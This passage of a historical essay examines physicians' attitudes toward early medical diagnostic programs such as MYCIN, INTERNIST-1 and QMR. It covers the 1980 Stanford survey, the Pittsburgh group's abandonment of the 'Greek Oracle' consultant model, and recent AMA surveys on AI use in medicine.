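| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | −0.26 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 | 0.00 |

Physicians wanted explanations above all, and most did not want the program to set the standard for their work. On average, they were prepared for it to make mistakes, but their answers varied so widely that at least a tenth must have agreed that a program should never make an incorrect diagnosis.

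The non-physicians rated every item at least slightly higher than the physicians did. The gap was largest for ease of use, which mattered much more to the computing and research people than to the doctors, who would be the ones typing.

### Who was keener, and what the course changed

Specialty was the only characteristic that predicted Acceptance. Surgeons accepted 4.35 of the eight uses on average, compared with 6.03 for internists, family doctors and paediatricians, and 5.67 for the remaining specialties, mainly radiology and pathology.

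Expectations varied more. Physicians in training averaged +0.64 and academics +0.55, but those in private practice averaged only +0.22. Physicians with extensive computing experience averaged +0.63, against +0.24 for those with little or none. Doctors less than ten years out of medical school were more hopeful than those with 10 to 20 years in practice, and people who had registered for the course were more hopeful than those who had not. Teach and Shortliffe describe the private practitioners' expectations as slightly negative, although +0.22 is on the hopeful side of neutral. They were right to worry about this group, because it was much closer than the academics to the intended users of these programs.

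None of these differences appeared on the Demand scale. Hopeful and doubtful physicians wanted much the same things from a program.

At the end of the course, Teach and Shortliffe gave the participants the same questionnaire again, and half of them completed it. Their score for self-reported knowledge of computing had risen from 15.0 to 25.5. Acceptance barely changed (5.8 before, 6.0 after), overall Expectations stayed the same, and the surgeons were as reluctant as before. The average Demand score rose from 0.44 to 0.72, though the order of the statements did not change.

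Teach and Shortliffe took the rise to mean that physicians who understood the technology better asked more of it and were serious about what they asked. This is plausible, but the physicians may simply have learned what the field thought was important. Their 15 teachers were physicians and computer scientists who were developing consultation programs, and they presented their own work and goals in the course. After two days, the physicians' average had moved most of the way to the non-physicians' 0.81, and many of the non-physicians worked in the field. We also don't know what the other half, who did not fill in the second questionnaire, would have answered.

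### Would physicians reject an accurate program?

The study's strongest conclusion is that "physicians will reject a system that dogmatically offers advice", even if its diagnoses are impressively accurate and its treatment plans reliable. Teach and Shortliffe call this clear. I think the ratings only partly support it, though I consider it likely on other grounds.

On accuracy, physicians responded only to statements that a program should *never* be wrong. A physician who disagreed might only have meant that colleagues make mistakes too and that a fallible program can still be useful, not that she would accept a less accurate program in return for explanations. No statement called for a program as accurate as a specialist, and no question made physicians choose between accuracy and explanation, so the survey cannot show that they valued explanation more. They might well reject an unexplained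 program that was right 60 per cent of the time and use one that was right 99 per cent of the time.

The list of statements came from researchers. Teach and Shortliffe tried to include the design issues that medical computing experts were then considering, and their own group cared most about explanation. None of the 15 statements concerned who should choose the questions during a consultation, or whether the physician should be able to propose her own diagnosis. Pople had heard physicians complain about this, but respondents had nowhere on the questionnaire to record such a complaint. The survey is therefore only indirect evidence about the Greek Oracle design.

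Teach and Shortliffe also concluded that physicians accept computers more readily as aids than as replacements. They based this on the Acceptance scale, where applications that helped with clinical practice scored higher than those that automated tasks physicians traditionally did themselves. In support, they pointed out that physicians had widely adopted CT scanning, which gives them better information and leaves them to manage the patient, but had resisted programs that take a patient's history, even though these were accurate and reliable. Teach and Shortliffe suspected that physicians saw the history-taking programs as a threat to a traditional role.

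Physicians might prefer a CT scanner to a history-taking program without feeling threatened, because the scanner shows them something they cannot see without it, whereas the program gives them something they can already get by talking to the patient. The Expectation ratings fit this explanation, since the physicians did not think that consultation programs would reduce the need for specialists or damage their own self-image, though the rating on self-image was mild (+0.32).

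### A small and friendly sample

The 146 physicians were an unusual group for 1980. More than half had some experience with computers, and 22 per cent reported extensive experience, which included designing computer systems. Only 45 per cent were in private practice. Course registrants made up 58 per cent of the sample, so the favorable averages depend heavily on people who had chosen to spend two days on the subject. The sample excludes the 88 physicians who did not answer two letters, and they may well have been the least interested.

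Teach and Shortliffe concede in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, because almost all the registrants were academics or had academic ties and the comparison group came from a similar population. Yet in their recommendations they see "no reason to assume" that a nationwide survey would come out very differently. The footnote's caution is more justified, though the Demand ratings probably generalise better than the rest, because they hardly differed between the kinds of physician in the study.

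A more basic limit is that the survey recorded opinions about programs that most physicians had no chance to use. In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey treated the six highest demands as goals and wrote that no existing consultation program met them all. They also noticed a "show me" attitude in a profession that had heard about the promise of computers for more than ten years. They proposed judging acceptance by whether clinicians return to a program voluntarily, a much harder test than a questionnaire.

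MYCIN addressed the top demand by explaining, when asked, why it requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. Its developers still never put it into routine use, because they were sure that physicians would find it unacceptable for mundane reasons. A user had to find a terminal, log on, and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. Most physicians were also satisfied with the way they chose antibiotics and saw no need for help. The developers' prediction was well informed, but nobody ran a trial to test it.

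Their next program, ONCOCIN, helped manage cancer patients on experimental chemotherapy. Physicians in a Stanford clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981. It replaced a paper form that they had to fill in anyway. Apart from a few essential items, they could enter what they liked in any order. Data entry took five to seven minutes. The program then proposed a treatment, which the physician could accept or change.

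### A better consultant, or something else?

From the ratings, Teach and Shortliffe inferred that physicians seemed to want a system that works "as much like a human consultant as possible". This inference points towards improving the consultant program rather than rejecting the Greek Oracle. Like INTERNIST-1, a human specialist takes in the case, asks questions and gives an opinion. She also explains her reasoning, listens when the referring doctor says "I was thinking of lupus", and notices when an answer makes no sense. A program that did all this would still deliver a diagnosis. The demands for common sense (0.75) and for simulating physicians' thinking (0.64) make little sense for a reference work, which isn't expected to reason like a doctor.

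The survey results fit well with Pople's proposal that CADUCEUS should criticise the physician's own view of a case. They also fit a tool that the physician steers, at least for the physicians who most disliked the idea of a program setting the standard of practice. The ratings don't show which they would have preferred, because Teach and Shortliffe did not offer them the choice.

ONCOCIN's users ran the session, yet the program still volunteered a recommendation at the end. A design can therefore let the physician control the conversation while the program produces the first conclusion. MYCIN controlled the conversation partly for technical reasons. Its developers had it ask specific questions because these needed only one- or two-word answers, whereas a program that let physicians begin by describing the patient would have had to understand ordinary English. They knew that a physician with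 a crucial fact would have to wait until MYCIN asked for it.

### Surveys before and after

Earlier surveys had mostly asked about computers in medicine generally. According to Teach and Shortliffe, Mayne and colleagues found little interest or faith in computing among physicians in 1968, while Startsman and Robinson found supportive attitudes in 1972. Melhorn and colleagues repeated that study in 1979 with almost identical results, but warned that physicians might still be reluctant to accept computers in clinical use. Teach and Shortliffe borrowed the format of the 1972 questionnaire and narrowed the subject to consultation programs.

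Later researchers returned to broader subjects. Singer and colleagues surveyed physicians in 1983 about computer databases. Anderson and colleagues, in *Why doctors don't use computers* (1986), studied 644 practising physicians, 141 residents and 148 medical students. The respondents saw that computers could improve care but worried about government and hospital control, privacy, and legal and ethical problems. Respondents to the Stanford survey had also considered government control the most likely harm. The practising physicians were more worried than the students and residents, as in the Stanford survey.

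The 1986 study included data on use, which Teach and Shortliffe did not have. It found that physicians' attitudes significantly affected how much they used a hospital information system. This is some reason to take stated opinions seriously, although a hospital information system does not offer a diagnosis, and a physician may welcome one kind of program and resent the other.

Munday and Young (1993), in *Consultant Attitudes on the Impact of Computers*, divided their questions into demands and expectations, as Teach and Shortliffe had. They wrote to 846 consultants (senior doctors), and 471 replied. Those who did not use computers had more worries than those who did, but the two groups wanted very similar things from a system. Munday and Young concluded that developers should meet the demands as they stood and work on reducing the worries. This pattern recurred in a larger sample a dozen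 years later, which is probably the best support for the Stanford finding that demands are the stable part of physicians' attitudes.

Despite physicians' favourable opinions, few, if any, consultation programs were actively advising physicians by 1987, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Stanford physicians may still have been sincere, since nobody had yet built the program they described.

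### What physicians ask of AI now

The largest recent survey is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which covered 1,692 American physicians in January and February 2026. 72 per cent of those who answered the question said they used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 38 per cent in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81 per cent includes another 9 per cent who weren't sure which uses their practice offered.

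Explanation, the top demand in 1980, is less prominent among today's priorities. The leading requirements on the AMA's list are proof of safety and effectiveness from a trusted body (88 per cent called it important), assured data privacy (86 per cent), a channel for reporting problems, malpractice cover, and smooth integration with electronic health records. In *Future Medical Artificial Intelligence Application Requirements and Expectations of Physicians* (2021), 276 of 303 physicians at German university hospitals wanted a scientific evaluation of an AI system before its introduction, but they split almost evenly on statements about algorithms whose logic people cannot follow. The Stanford list had no item about independent testing, so nobody knows how the physicians of 1980 would have rated it against explanation. The newer results therefore do not show that physicians have stopped caring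 about explanations.

Physicians still want programs that fit into their working day. Portability came second in 1980, and in *Partners in Practice* (2025), a focus-group study of primary care physicians, one participant complained of technologies that "often require me to work for the systems". MYCIN's developers had expected the same complaint. Physicians in the focus groups were also frustrated at having no part in designing the technology, and in the AMA survey 85 per cent wanted either to be consulted on decisions about adopting AI or to be responsible for them.

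Some of the fears physicians reported in 1980 have persisted, and one has partly reversed. Privacy is now the only item on which more AMA respondents expect AI to do harm than good. Liability remains a concern, and physicians in 2026 ranked clear rules on it as the regulatory step that would most increase their trust. In 1980 physicians thought increased government control was the most likely harm, but in the AMA's 2024 survey 47 per cent ranked increased oversight first among the regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI. The two items differ somewhat, since the first was about control of physicians and the second about control of the tools.

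The preference for aids over replacements is still official policy. In the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, chief executive John Whyte says the technology must "enhance—not replace—physicians". Physicians seem less strict about individual tasks. Seven in ten thought handing some clinical tasks to AI could ease burnout. But 70 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills, compared with 28 per cent who had the same worry about themselves.

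In the 2026 survey, the most common use of AI among physicians was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39 per cent, up from 13 per cent in 2024. Only 17 per cent used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12 per cent, even though physicians named diagnostic ability as one of the areas where they expected AI to help most.

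## Why the Pittsburgh group gave up the model

After the 1982 evaluation, the Pittsburgh group planned a better consultant that could do the kinds of reasoning INTERNIST-1 had lacked. They had not concluded from the evaluation that the design was wrong. They changed course in the mid-1980s, largely because that consultant would have taken more work than Myers was prepared to do. They made their general argument against the Greek Oracle model afterwards.

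### A better consultant, five to ten years off

Miller (1984), in *INTERNIST-1/CADUCEUS*, listed the faults that still kept the program from ordinary physicians. The 19 cases had exposed these faults, and Miller wrote that the group had to correct them before anyone could use CADUCEUS. He did not expect it to be ready for the general medical community for another five to ten years.

Miller also named four problems that he thought every diagnostic consultant program faced. Developers had to design an efficient human interface, complete their knowledge bases, make the programs reason beyond simple rules of thumb, and find a way to validate them for clinical use. He listed the interface first, but treated it as a step toward a working consultant. In the paper's summary, he did not discuss who should control the consultation.

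In his later history, Miller cites this paper, the 1990 editorial and another 1990 article for his recognition that the oracle model "was no longer tenable". This dates his change of mind rather early, since even if he already had doubts in 1984, he was still forecasting when physicians would get the next consultant.

Many people in the field then thought the programs simply needed to reason better. William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University, and Ramesh Patil and Peter Szolovits of MIT made this case in 1987 in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. One of the two kinds of program they described, which included MYCIN, chained together hundreds of if-then rules. As developers added rules, the new ones interfered with the old in ways that were hard to predict. Such programs had succeeded mainly outside medicine, for example in finding faults in telephone lines, where people can tolerate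 an occasional missed fault.

INTERNIST-1 was the other kind of program, which compared the patient's findings with stored profiles. Schwartz and colleagues found its performance often impressive, but thought these programs could not handle the ways real illness departs from the profile. A disease may look different from one patient to the next and change as it develops. A second disease or an earlier treatment can also alter the findings. They thought the remedy was to give programs knowledge of how diseases produce their effects, as Pople wanted to do with CADUCEUS.

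Patil had already built a program that reasoned in this way about disturbances of the blood's acidity and salts. Szolovits and Pauker later described how it worked. It held five descriptions of the same physiology, ranging from simple associations to detailed biochemistry, and was supposed to use the more detailed ones only when the simple explanation failed. In practice, any unexpected finding tended to make it go straight to the most detailed level. This was tolerable in a narrow field, but in general medicine it would have meant a long and laborious analysis of every case that departed from the textbook.

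While they waited for better programs, Schwartz and colleagues saw "interim payoffs" in what already existed. A physician could look up INTERNIST-1's numerical ratings, which were more useful than a textbook's "frequently" or "uncommonly". Their source for this idea was a report by the Pittsburgh group on QMR. A simple program could also use the same facts to list possible diagnoses. The list would usually be too long to narrow the search much, but it would help her check that she had overlooked nothing. They also thought it far easier for a program to criticise a physician's plan than to create one. So in 1987 three sympathetic observers regarded something very like QMR as a stopgap until a true consultant could be built. Three years later, QMR's makers presented it as the replacement for the Greek Oracle model.

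### The person-century

The project split in the mid-1980s. Pople and his colleagues worked on new procedures that could handle time, anatomy and severity, under the names INTERNIST-II and CADUCEUS. These procedures needed facts that the old disease profiles lacked, such as the order in which a disease's findings appear and how severe each becomes.

Myers had built the profiles from published reports, and the reports mostly lacked this information. According to Miller, physicians had no common way of describing how an illness develops over time, and few who published case series had tried to describe it. Myers required that two separate groups report a finding before he entered it, so he would have had very little to add.

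Myers, then about 70, remarked that he had already given ten years of work to the knowledge base and did not have another "person-century" left in his lifetime for Pople's version. He was surely exaggerating, but the figure gives an idea of the scale. Miller estimates that the old knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years by 2010, half the amount Myers imagined for the new one.

The two sides do not seem to have disagreed about the physician's role. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the researchers planned to evaluate CADUCEUS by first studying "cooperative human/machine problem solving", then measuring the program's accuracy, the value of its questions and explanations, and whether potential users accepted it. Their aim was to distribute it to practitioners. Pople also wanted the program to take in the physician's own view of a case, so it would still have been a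 consultant, but the physician would not have had to wait in silence for its answer. Myers gave up on CADUCEUS because of the labour it required.

Miller and Myers kept the old profiles and looked for another use for them. Miller had a start on this because one of his early jobs was to print the whole knowledge base, several hundred pages long, for Myers every month. After the IBM PC appeared, he copied the files from Stanford to his own machine and wrote programs that let Myers sort and display them as he liked. He later added diagnostic procedures resembling those of INTERNIST-1, and the result became QMR. The project's first user-steered tool therefore began as a way for Myers to look up material that he had mostly written himself.

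The group kept the profiles, and with them most of the faults that Miller had wanted to correct in 1984. Myers wrote that the problem of time remained unsolved in QMR as well. But this kind of fault does less harm in a tool that the physician steers. A physician who asks which diseases can cause certain findings knows in what order her patient developed them and can strike out the diseases that don't fit. When a program announces a diagnosis, nobody makes this correction unless the physician is prepared to overrule the program.

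This is a good reason for changing the design, perhaps the group's best, but it applies only to unreliable programs. If someone had built Pople's CADUCEUS and shown that it worked, there would have been less need for the physician to catch its mistakes.

### The editorial of 1990

Miller and Masarie published the general argument as a two-page editorial. They recalled the enthusiasm of the 1970s and accepted that artificial intelligence techniques were useful components of medical software, although the techniques had not come into wide use. They believed that physicians had failed to accept the programs partly because early developers had adopted an "ambitious model" of diagnostic support. They illustrated this with the change in their own attitude over the preceding decade.

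Shortliffe, whose MYCIN was one of the programs the Pittsburgh group criticised, agreed with them and restated their case as two objections. The Greek Oracle model made no use of physicians' special skills as observers. It also gave users too little control over the interaction, so they could not choose how to apply the program's knowledge to their cases.

The evidence did not support a stronger word than "contributed." Nobody had given one group of physicians an oracle and another a tool they could steer, with the same facts in both, and compared how often each group came back. Few physicians could run INTERNIST-1, so few had the chance to reject it. Schwartz and colleagues argued that the programs were not good enough to rely on, which explains their disuse equally well.

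By 1994 physicians were using some programs that deliver a conclusion, which offers one way to separate the two explanations. Miller complained in his review of that year that articles on the subject usually began with the misleading claim that no diagnostic system was in widespread use, when diagnostic systems, many of them simple, had become ubiquitous. His examples of specialised systems include programs that interpret electrocardiograms, and Schwartz and colleagues had already mentioned programs that evaluated tests of lung function. Such a program gives its reading without asking the physician what she would like to know, yet physicians use it. It has one narrow job and gets its measurements from a machine, so the physician loses very little by not being in charge. Still, these programs suggest that a lack of control was not enough by itself to make physicians refuse a diagnosis.

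Miller and Masarie also had an interest in the outcome, because their editorial recommended the kind of product they had made. In 1990, the year it appeared, Masarie left the university to form a company that sold QMR, and Miller later received royalties from it, most of which he says he gave to charity. Their argument may still be sound.

### Whether surveys changed their minds

Attitude surveys seem to have had little to do with the change. Teach and Shortliffe's study is not among the 15 references in the 1984 paper, the 14 in the 1990 editorial or the 79 in Miller's history. Eight of the 1984 references concern searching the medical literature or keeping databases of patients, so Miller was at least reading about tools that physicians steer. The editorial cites seven general works on medical artificial intelligence and expert systems, six papers from the Pittsburgh group and one article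 by Marsden Blois.

A short editorial has to leave things out, and Miller and Masarie may well have known the survey, since one of the seven general works is a collection that Shortliffe helped to edit. But the omission fits their argument, because the survey had no question about who should run the consultation. Schwartz and colleagues did cite the survey, to support their view that a program, like any consultant, must justify its conclusions to the physician responsible for the patient. Even Shortliffe, who co-wrote the survey, did not cite it when he endorsed the editorial.

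Miller attributes the change to the project's own experience. He uses the story of QMR to illustrate his advice to other developers, which is to keep what works and reinvent the rest when feedback suggests that a project is stuck. Pople had reported complaints from INTERNIST-1's few users as early as 1982.

### Ninety minutes, a fixed vocabulary and a computer at Stanford

Miller's history gives the most complete list of reasons. Three are practical: a case took 60 to 90 minutes, the vocabulary was fixed, and users needed an account on SUMEX-AIM, the research computer at Stanford.

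Physicians spent the 60 to 90 minutes reading the chart and translating it into the program's terms, typing in the findings, and watching while the program slowly worked through the case. A faster computer would have shortened only the last step. Even with a tool they steer themselves, physicians still have to translate and enter the case by hand whenever they want an answer that depends on all of it.

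An oracle is still at a disadvantage because it always needs the whole case, whereas a physician who wants to know what else resembles lupus has to enter only the name of the disease. A human consultant also needs the whole case, but she collects it herself by reading the chart and seeing the patient. With INTERNIST-1, the physician seeking help had to do that work.

If a program could take the findings directly from the hospital's records, most of this objection would disappear. Miller wrote in his 1994 review that diagnostic programs were most likely to succeed where laboratory and hospital systems already captured the data, because the physician would not have to type it all in to obtain "a diagnostic consultation". AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, quotes the passage. Miller did not object there to the consultation itself. Szolovits and Pauker called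 the lack of usable clinical data perhaps the greatest limitation on medical decision support, and expected it to trouble most practices for at least another decade. Miller's 2002 slides are subtitled *From Standalone "Oracles" to "Assistance Integrated into Clinical Workflow"*, where "standalone" is as much a criticism as "oracles".

The rigid vocabulary was a separate obstacle, and Myers admitted that it made INTERNIST-1 difficult for newcomers. The user had to type ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT exactly, while QMR would accept PAI ABD RUQ. This saved typing, but the physician still had to work out which of more than 4,000 listed findings matched what she had seen. Any program that cannot process ordinary language has this problem, whether the physician or the program directs the consultation.

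A physician may notice that a patient looks much more ill than his test results suggest. If an oracle's vocabulary has no term for this, its diagnosis will not take it into account. Miller and Masarie may have had this further difficulty in mind when they wrote about physicians' skills as observers. A physician who uses the program only to look things up can give the observation whatever weight she likes. This is a reason not to accept an oracle's conclusion as final. It is a weaker reason for not wanting to hear the conclusion, since she can correct the diagnosis for what the program missed, if she remembers to.

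Access to SUMEX-AIM has nothing to do with the oracle design. Miller saw that microcomputers in every clinician's office might offer "diagnostic decision support for the masses", and these machines could run an oracle as well as any other program. QMR ran on them and offered help at three levels, the highest of which was a consultant like INTERNIST-1. The group kept the oracle as one choice among several.

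### What a physician can still do with a hard case

The remaining reason in Miller's history is that the members of the project "came to realize" that few clinicians lost all their diagnostic abilities when they faced a difficult case. Faster computers and automatic records would not change this, so it is the only one of Miller's premises that might count against oracles in general.

Miller does not cite a study for this claim, but the 1982 evaluation supports him. The cases were hard enough for a leading journal to publish, yet the hospital's clinicians found nearly two-thirds of the major diagnoses, so a program that takes over the whole case leaves much of their skill unused.

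Those clinicians also missed the rest, and a physician who has overlooked a disease can't be relied on to ask about it. It follows from Miller's premise that she needs only partial help, but not that she can tell which part or that she should steer. A program could respect her abilities just as much by taking her view of the case first and then raising, without being asked, whatever she had left out.

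*Clinical Judgment and Computers* (Blois, 1980), which Miller and Masarie cite, divides the work between physician and computer more carefully. Blois argued that medical care involves many kinds of inference, all of which people can make by judgment and some of which computers can make by computation. He thought the evidence made it possible to identify the cases suited to computation, and that the important question was "Where must we use human beings?" On this view, computers are most useful late in a case, when the physician has narrowed the problem to a few well-defined diseases. Early on, when the patient could have almost anything, the physician depends more on judgment.

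INTERNIST-1's wrong start on the leptospirosis case partly supports this, but the program already left much of the early work to the physician. Blois's distinction is therefore mainly an argument against letting the program decide what the problem is, which Pople considered its most important contribution. It is a much weaker argument against letting the program choose between the last few candidates, the step at which a Greek Oracle program gives its diagnosis.

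Miller later turned the premise about people into a test for diagnostic programs. In his 1996 formulation, which Berner (2003) quotes in *Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a program passes if "the user plus the system is better than the unaided user" at a specified task. An oracle could pass, since it does not matter who asked the questions. The test also does not measure how well the program works alone. That was reasonable for INTERNIST-1, which found fewer diagnoses than the hospital's clinicians even on cases chosen to suit it. If a program did better than the clinicians, one would also have to check whether the physician improved its answers or made them worse.

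### Diagnosis without doctors

In 1990, the year of the editorial, Mazoué argued the opposite in *Diagnosis Without Doctors*. He rejected what both sides called the Standard View, that diagnostic programs may help physicians but cannot replace them. Miller replied in the same journal, the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, with *Why the Standard View Is Standard*. By Miller's account, Mazoué started from the many errors that people make in diagnosis, then claimed that collecting the data and making the diagnosis are independent tasks, and that recent programs had done well enough for people to consider "human-assisted computer diagnosis".

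Mazoué's complaint about errors was well founded. The Pittsburgh project had begun with the same complaint, and Miller was still making it in 2010, when he cited an article that called diagnostic errors the "next frontier for patient safety".

Most of the argument depends on the claim that collecting findings is independent of diagnosing. If that is true, anyone who can examine a patient competently could record the findings, and the best diagnostician available, human or machine, could do the rest. The clinicopathological conferences offer some support, because expert discussants working from a written case found more of the diagnoses than the clinicians who had looked after the patients. But the discussants had the results of questions and tests that those clinicians had chosen, guided by their own suspicions. The discussants also knew that the case was unusual enough to be worth discussing.

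Miller replied that diagnosis is much more than attaching the name of a disease to a list of findings. In a passage he repeats in his history, he describes the physician as drawing out part of the patient's life story, including the patient's situation before the illness, how the illness appeared, how it has affected the patient's life, and how the patient understands it. He adds in the history that questions and tests may continue for a long time, and that sometimes the physician tries a treatment and learns the diagnosis from the response. On this account, the physician is diagnosing while she collects the data.

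This argument works well against a program that receives a finished list of findings and returns a diagnosis, but less well against INTERNIST-1, which chose its later questions according to the diseases under consideration. If collecting findings and reaching a diagnosis belong together, one could equally argue that the program should do both. So Miller also needs his claim that efficient and ethical diagnosis takes a broad knowledge of people as well as of disease. A physician may guess from a patient's manner that he drinks more than he admits and ask again in a different way, whereas INTERNIST-1 would have accepted the patient's denial.

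Miller also replied that the programs of the day were not reliable enough to take over from people. The published figures supported him, and Mazoué had little evidence for his optimism in general medicine. But this reply depended on the state of the programs in 1990, so Mazoué could have accepted it and still expected better programs to prove him right.

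## Quick Medical Reference: what the physician could ask of it

QMR grew out of the programs that let Myers browse the knowledge base on a personal computer. First, Soffer and Miller (1985), in *QUICK (QUick Index to Caduceus Knowledge)*, presented the profiles as an electronic textbook of medicine. A reader can use a textbook without having a patient and stop once she has found what she wants, so the idea was already very different from a consultation.

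Miller expanded the textbook displays into QMR using two new products that made larger programs practical on a small computer. IBM's PC-AT had a more powerful chip, and Borland's Turbo Pascal was a programming system. Masarie, who had spent two years training as a surgeon and wanted more intellectually demanding work, joined as a volunteer and by 1985–86 was an equal partner in writing the code. By then the knowledge base described 570 diseases (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 1986, *The INTERNIST-1/QUICK MEDICAL REFERENCE Project*).

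According to Miller, QMR aimed to use the existing knowledge base to help clinicians with the diagnostic dilemmas they commonly met. It was a toolkit that offered several views of a case, each within seconds or a few minutes. Miller and Masarie (1989), in *Use of the Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Program as a Tool*, describe its three levels as an electronic textbook, a "spreadsheet" for combining simple diagnostic ideas, and an expert consultant.

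### The electronic textbook

At the first level the physician asks about a disease or a finding, and the program displays the relevant part of the knowledge base in a useful order. Miller says only that QMR sorted the entries "appropriately", so the right-hand column below is inferred from what the stored ratings mean.

| The physician's question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| What are the most common findings of acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited disease? | Its profile, sorted by frequency |
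| Which items of the history and physical examination best confirm a suspicion of lupus? | Those parts of the lupus profile, sorted by evoking strength |
| Which diseases predispose a patient to a heart attack? | The links between diagnoses |
| Which diseases have findings that closely resemble those of gout? | A comparison of the gout profile with the others |
| Which diseases can cause jaundice? | Every profile that contains jaundice, sorted by evoking strength and frequency |

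Sorted by frequency, the profile of alcoholic hepatitis begins with a liver function blood test result and two liver biopsy features that nearly every patient has. Fever, loss of appetite and recent vomiting, which most patients have, come soon after. But these three have an evoking strength of 0, so they fall to the bottom when the physician sorts by evoking strength. If she limits that second list to what she can learn at the bedside, four items tie for first: recent drinking, chronic alcoholism, tenderness over the liver, and spider angiomata (small, branching blood vessels in the skin). She can use the frequency order to see what to expect in a patient who has the disease, and the evoking strength order to decide what to look for when she doesn't yet know whether he has it.

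A printed textbook usually has only one of these orders. It is also hard to search from a finding to the diseases that cause it, as a physician with an undiagnosed patient needs to do. QMR reversed its disease profiles to list the possible causes of each of more than 4,250 findings. By 1989 it covered about 600 diseases, with an average of 85 findings and eight associated diseases each.

Myers called this a quick way to get "at least orienting clinical information", and said that practising clinicians as well as students had found it useful.

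### Four findings and 135 possibilities

The second level is for a physician who has a few findings but no disease in mind. Its best-documented part, the Relationships function, takes a small number of findings that worry her and searches for the disease, or set of closely related diseases, that best fits them.

In Miller's example, the physician entered four findings: fever, a systolic murmur (a sound the blood makes as the heart contracts) heard at the left edge of the breastbone, a slightly enlarged spleen, and a haematocrit below 35. The haematocrit is the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells, and a value this low usually means anaemia. QMR quickly returned a ranked list of 135 possibilities. Subacute bacterial endocarditis, a slowly developing infection of the heart's lining and valves, ranked first. The list also included acute lymphocytic leukaemia, and rheumatoid arthritis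 complicated by Felty's syndrome and the anaemia of chronic disease.

That last entry is a combination of three diagnoses. Felty's syndrome can explain the enlarged spleen, anaemia of chronic disease can explain the low haematocrit, and rheumatoid arthritis links these two conditions. INTERNIST-1 could give credit for such links only after it had settled on one of the diseases. The Relationships function compares whole combinations with single diseases from the start, which is presumably feasible because it has only a handful of findings to explain.

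No physician will investigate 135 possibilities. She is more likely to read the first part of the list and look for anything she has overlooked. Suppose she had attributed the fever to a lingering virus. Endocarditis can destroy a heart valve, and a few blood cultures may reveal it, so she has good reason to test for it even if she thinks it unlikely. She also has reason to check the blood cells promptly for leukaemia. If the patient's joints are normal, she can skip the arthritis at once. QMR ranked diseases by how well they fit the findings, and she adds what she knows about the patient and the harm of missing each disease.

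She may also decide that she asked the wrong question. Fever and anaemia can each cause a soft systolic murmur in a healthy heart. If she thinks one of them caused this murmur, it is no longer a separate clue, and she can remove it and run the search again, which may produce quite a different list.

Given the same four findings, INTERNIST-1 would have begun a long series of questions, and any diagnosis it concluded would have been final. Endocarditis's first place in QMR's list means only that it fits these four findings best. QMR has not checked for evidence against endocarditis, and it does nothing more until the physician acts.

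The contrast depends partly on the physician, though, since a tired one can take the first disease on the list as the answer. The list also helps much less when the right disease is ranked ninetieth.

### Testing a diagnosis the physician already has

Unlike INTERNIST-1, QMR could examine the physician's own diagnosis. She entered the case, named the disease she suspected, and received three ranked lists:

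- findings the patient has that the disease explains
- findings the patient lacks that the disease would lead her to expect
- findings she has not mentioned that would be good next steps towards confirming it

For the patient with alcoholic hepatitis whose score was 14 points under INTERNIST-1's rules, the first list would contain his drinking, jaundice, loss of appetite, enlarged liver, raised enzyme and Mallory bodies. The second would contain fever. The third might include liver tenderness, which is common in the disease and among its more telling signs, and which the physician could check by pressing on his abdomen. INTERNIST-1 had drawn up much the same lists for every candidate disease but used them to calculate a score, whereas QMR showed them to the physician and let her judge.

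INTERNIST-1 also kept a list of findings that the disease does not explain, but Miller's description of the QMR function leaves it out. This patient had one such finding, which would have been missing from all three lists. A careful physician could discover it by checking which of the findings she had entered did not appear in the first list. But unexplained findings are often the best reason to doubt a diagnosis, and a physician who is attached to hers is the least likely to look for them. Pople had wanted a program that would criticise the physician's view, but the function as Miller describes it did more to help her confirm that view.

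QMR could also help once a diagnosis was settled. If the physician entered "diabetes mellitus" and asked to screen for complications, QMR followed the links from diabetes to the diseases it can lead to and merged their most useful findings into one list. These included hard exudates (fatty deposits in the retina) as a sign of diabetic eye disease, protein in the urine as a sign of kidney damage, and findings of coronary artery disease. This checklist for the next appointment addressed one of Myers's original worries, since a busy practitioner may know every item on it and still forget to check one.

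QMR's patient case simulator used the knowledge base in reverse, randomly generating cases for trainees to diagnose. Miller calls the cases "quasi-realistic". In a real patient one abnormality leads to another, but a disease profile mostly records only that both occur. In 1987 and 1989 Parker and Miller published papers on adding knowledge of causes so that the simulated patients would be adequate. In their 1989 paper, Miller and Masarie reported an enthusiastic response from medical students and junior hospital doctors at several sites. They called this use preliminary, and enthusiasm at a demonstration is weak evidence of learning.

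In 1991 the group added ready-made search terms to QMR for use in Grateful Med, the National Library of Medicine's program for searching journal articles. A physician could then find papers on a diagnosis without writing the search herself.

### The consultant that stayed

At its third level, QMR acted as an expert consultant, using procedures like INTERNIST-1's. The physician could ask what the patient had, given everything in the chart. The makers kept this mode even after announcing the demise of the design it came from. This was consistent with Miller and Masarie's objection, which was to a program whose only service was to take over the case. In QMR, the physician could choose a consultation, as she might call in a colleague, or never use one.

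The division into levels was less clear in the commercial version that Gaspar and Ebell (1997) assessed for family doctors in *Software Reviews*. A user could enter up to six findings and press a button for a differential diagnosis, or build a case from between 6 and 200 findings, marking each as present or absent, and have the program propose diagnoses. Both methods produced a list of diseases, and the physician had to decide what to do with it. Selecting a disease opened a window from which she could call up its complications, tests to help confirm or exclude it, questions to ask the patient, and its code in the standard classification.

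### What steering asks of the physician

INTERNIST-1's user followed the same procedure every time, but a physician using QMR had to know what kind of question she wanted to ask. If she wanted to test a diagnosis but asked for the disease's common findings, the answer was correct but did not test the diagnosis. Knowing which kind of question to ask was harder than the makers expected. Miller recalls that physicians who came to learn QMR imagined functions it lacked and overlooked some of those it had.

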